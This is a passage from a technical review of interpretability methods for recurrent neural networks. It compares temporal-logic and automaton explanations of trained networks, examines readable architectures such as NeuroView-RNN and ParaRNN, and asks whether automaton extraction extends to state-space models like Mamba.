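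In one test, an LSTM had learned to accept the words that contain an a, and the query covered all words that contain a b. LEXR correctly returned the five-part formula "eventually a and eventually b". The formula matched the network on every test word and took 13 seconds on average to find. L* with random sampling took 218 seconds and produced automata with 27 states on average, which matched the network on 98.5 per cent of the test words.

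The comparison understates how readable automata can be. The smallest automaton for "contains an a and a b" has four states and is easy to follow. The extra 23 states probably record mistakes that the network makes on unusual words, and the formula is shorter partly because it leaves these mistakes out. A reader may prefer the formula for understanding what the network has learned, but needs the extra states to find its errors.

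Neither automata nor temporal logic formulas are always shorter. An automaton for the binary words whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1 needs 1,024 states, while a formula only has to require a 1 with exactly nine symbols after it. But temporal logic covers only some of the regular languages. For example, no formula can express that a word has an even number of 1s, which an automaton can track with two states.

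LEXR also did poorly when the correct answer was complicated. Ghosh and Neider asked twelve queries about a network trained on balanced brackets. LEXR's formulas were fully accurate for nine of them and never had more than eight parts, while the automata averaged at least 44 states on every query. But for nine of the twelve queries, such as the one about words that start with a closing bracket, the network should accept either nothing or only words without brackets. These are probably the nine that LEXR answered correctly. On the other three it always ran out of time, and its formulas were right for only 54 per cent of the test words. The automata were more accurate on three queries, presumably the same ones.

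Ghosh and Neider measure readability by the number of parts in a formula or states in an automaton, but they did not test either form with readers. A formula with eight parts and several nested "untils" may be harder to understand than an automaton with eight states, so these counts cannot show which form people understand better.

### Proof and understanding can come apart

Suppose a network with a state layer gives an exact automaton with ten symbols and 10,000 states, which are identified only by number. A model checker can search all 100,000 transitions in a moment and prove that no word leads to a forbidden output. A person reading one transition per second would need about 28 hours. They would then know, for example, that symbol 3 leads from state 4,117 to state 902, but not what either state represents.

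Suppose someone summarises a network for film reviews in five states, including "praise so far" and "praise, then the word 'but'". A reader can see within a minute that the network gives extra weight to whatever follows "but", which helps explain how the network works. But if the summary agrees with the network on 95 per cent of reviews, it cannot be used to prove that the network handles any particular review correctly.

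A network can therefore be verifiable without being explainable, or the reverse. A proof requires the automaton to match the network at every step, however many states it has and whether or not they are named. To understand the network, a reader needs few states with good names but can tolerate some mismatches. Forming clusters helps with both only if the clusters are few, have meanings that people can state, and support an exact automaton. This is plausible for digit-by-digit addition, but much less so for language.

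The 10,000-state automaton can still help explain the network, because people can query it without reading it. They can use a model checker to find the shortest accepted word with some unexpected property and then study that word. They can also propose a formula, perhaps one from LEXR, and have a program check whether it matches the automaton on every word covered by the query. Ghosh and Neider's explanation is approximate because they had only the network and had to rely on samples. An exact automaton would let them prove the explanation.

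### Networks that people can read without clusters

Some researchers make recurrent networks more readable without giving them discrete states. In Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, the change concerns only the output. An ordinary classifier uses the last hidden state, while NeuroView-RNN uses the hidden states from all T steps:

score = V(1) · ReLU(h(1)) + … + V(T) · ReLU(h(T)).

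Each class has its own weights V for every step, so a user can see which steps count for or against that class. On most of 20 time-series datasets, this design was at least as accurate as ordinary recurrent networks, and sometimes much more accurate. It was slightly less accurate on film reviews, at 90.1 per cent against 91.9 for a GRU with the same word vectors.

The weights show when the network detected something relevant, but not what it detected. A large weight on step 17 may reflect an input from step 3 that the hidden state has carried forward. The recurrent function r, which carries that information, is as opaque as before. The number of weights also grows with the length of the input. The film reviews had up to 1,000 steps, with shorter ones padded to that length, so a network with 128 units has 128,000 weights for each class. A proof for sequences of every length is impossible because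 the output has no weights for steps beyond the maximum length.

*ParaRNN* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the recurrent part instead. It divides the hidden state into small groups, usually of two units, and lets each group receive feedback only from itself. A further layer combines the groups. If the units are linear, the influence on a group of an input from j steps ago either shrinks in proportion to λʲ or follows a damped wave, such as γʲ cos(jθ). In hourly data, a wave that repeats every 24 steps would point to a daily cycle.

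This restriction does not seem to reduce accuracy much. In forecasting tests on electricity and weather data, the divided version of a simple recurrent network did better than the ordinary version in 27 comparisons and worse in 7. On handwritten digits read in a scrambled order, accuracy rose from 90.3 to 93.9 per cent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the combining layer may account for part of this gain. For LSTMs and GRUs, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on the same digits and on small photographs read pixel by pixel.

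The patterns are exact only for linear units, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear units make them harder to interpret. The one-unit networks from earlier sections show how large the error can be. With a recurrent weight of 0.9, a value shrinks to 11 per cent after fifteen 0s, and the linear pattern is roughly right in predicting 0.9¹⁵, or 21 per cent. With a weight of 3, saturation makes disturbances shrink and the network retains a 1 indefinitely, whereas the linear pattern predicts that the influence of a past input triples at every step.

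A recurrence pattern therefore suits a network whose memory fades, as in many forecasting tasks, while an automaton suits one that keeps one of a few facts for as long as necessary. Saturation makes the automaton clearer but the recurrence pattern less accurate.

### Language tasks and current recurrent models

Researchers have tried to find automata in language networks since at least 1998, but their attempts remain coarse. Muškardin and colleagues describe two examples besides the film-review study by Dong and colleagues. In 1998, Schellhammer and others built a state diagram of a grammar, but their network had only two hidden units. In 2020, Hou and Zhou extracted automata from gated networks but allowed only two clusters for their language task. Barberan and colleagues mention a recurrent network for classifying text that is based on a finite automaton, but they think it would be hard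 to adapt to other applications.

DeepSeer provides the best evidence on whether a state diagram helps people understand a language network, but its networks were not trained to form clusters. Ginn and colleagues did train networks to form clusters, using real words, but they measured the accuracy of the extracted machines, not whether people understood them. No published study seems to have trained a network to form clusters on a language task and then tested whether readers understand it better than an ordinary one. The clusters may also be unclear, since they rarely matched the natural states even in networks trained on context-free languages.

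The recurrent models closest to today's large language models are state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. *GHOST* (2026) describes a state-space model as a system whose hidden state changes over time in response to an input. In Mamba, the current input also determines how strongly it affects the hidden state and how the hidden state affects the output.

Most research on explaining Mamba does not look for automata. *LaTIM* (2025) describes Mamba's internal decisions as opaque and rewrites its computations to show how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to another. This lets researchers use methods developed for transformers. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies small models trained to recall which value belonged to which key. Their hidden state has no clear interpretation by itself, but projecting it onto the vocabulary reveals a table of the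 stored pairs. This memory is readable without any clusters, although the task is artificial. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (October 2026) found few studies that thoroughly examine explanations for Mamba models.

Nobody seems to have published a finite automaton extracted from a state-space model or tested the clustering hypothesis on one, though a small study may have gone unnoticed. The results for older networks may not carry over, because saturated tanh units hold each cluster of hidden states together in those networks, and a Mamba layer applies no such function between one hidden state and the next. It multiplies the old state by factors between 0 and 1 and adds new content. If two copies of a layer start from different hidden states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them can only shrink. A factor very close to 1 lets the layer preserve information for a long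 time, but disturbances then barely fade as well. Clusters might still form in such a model, but saturation of the recurrent units could not be the cause.
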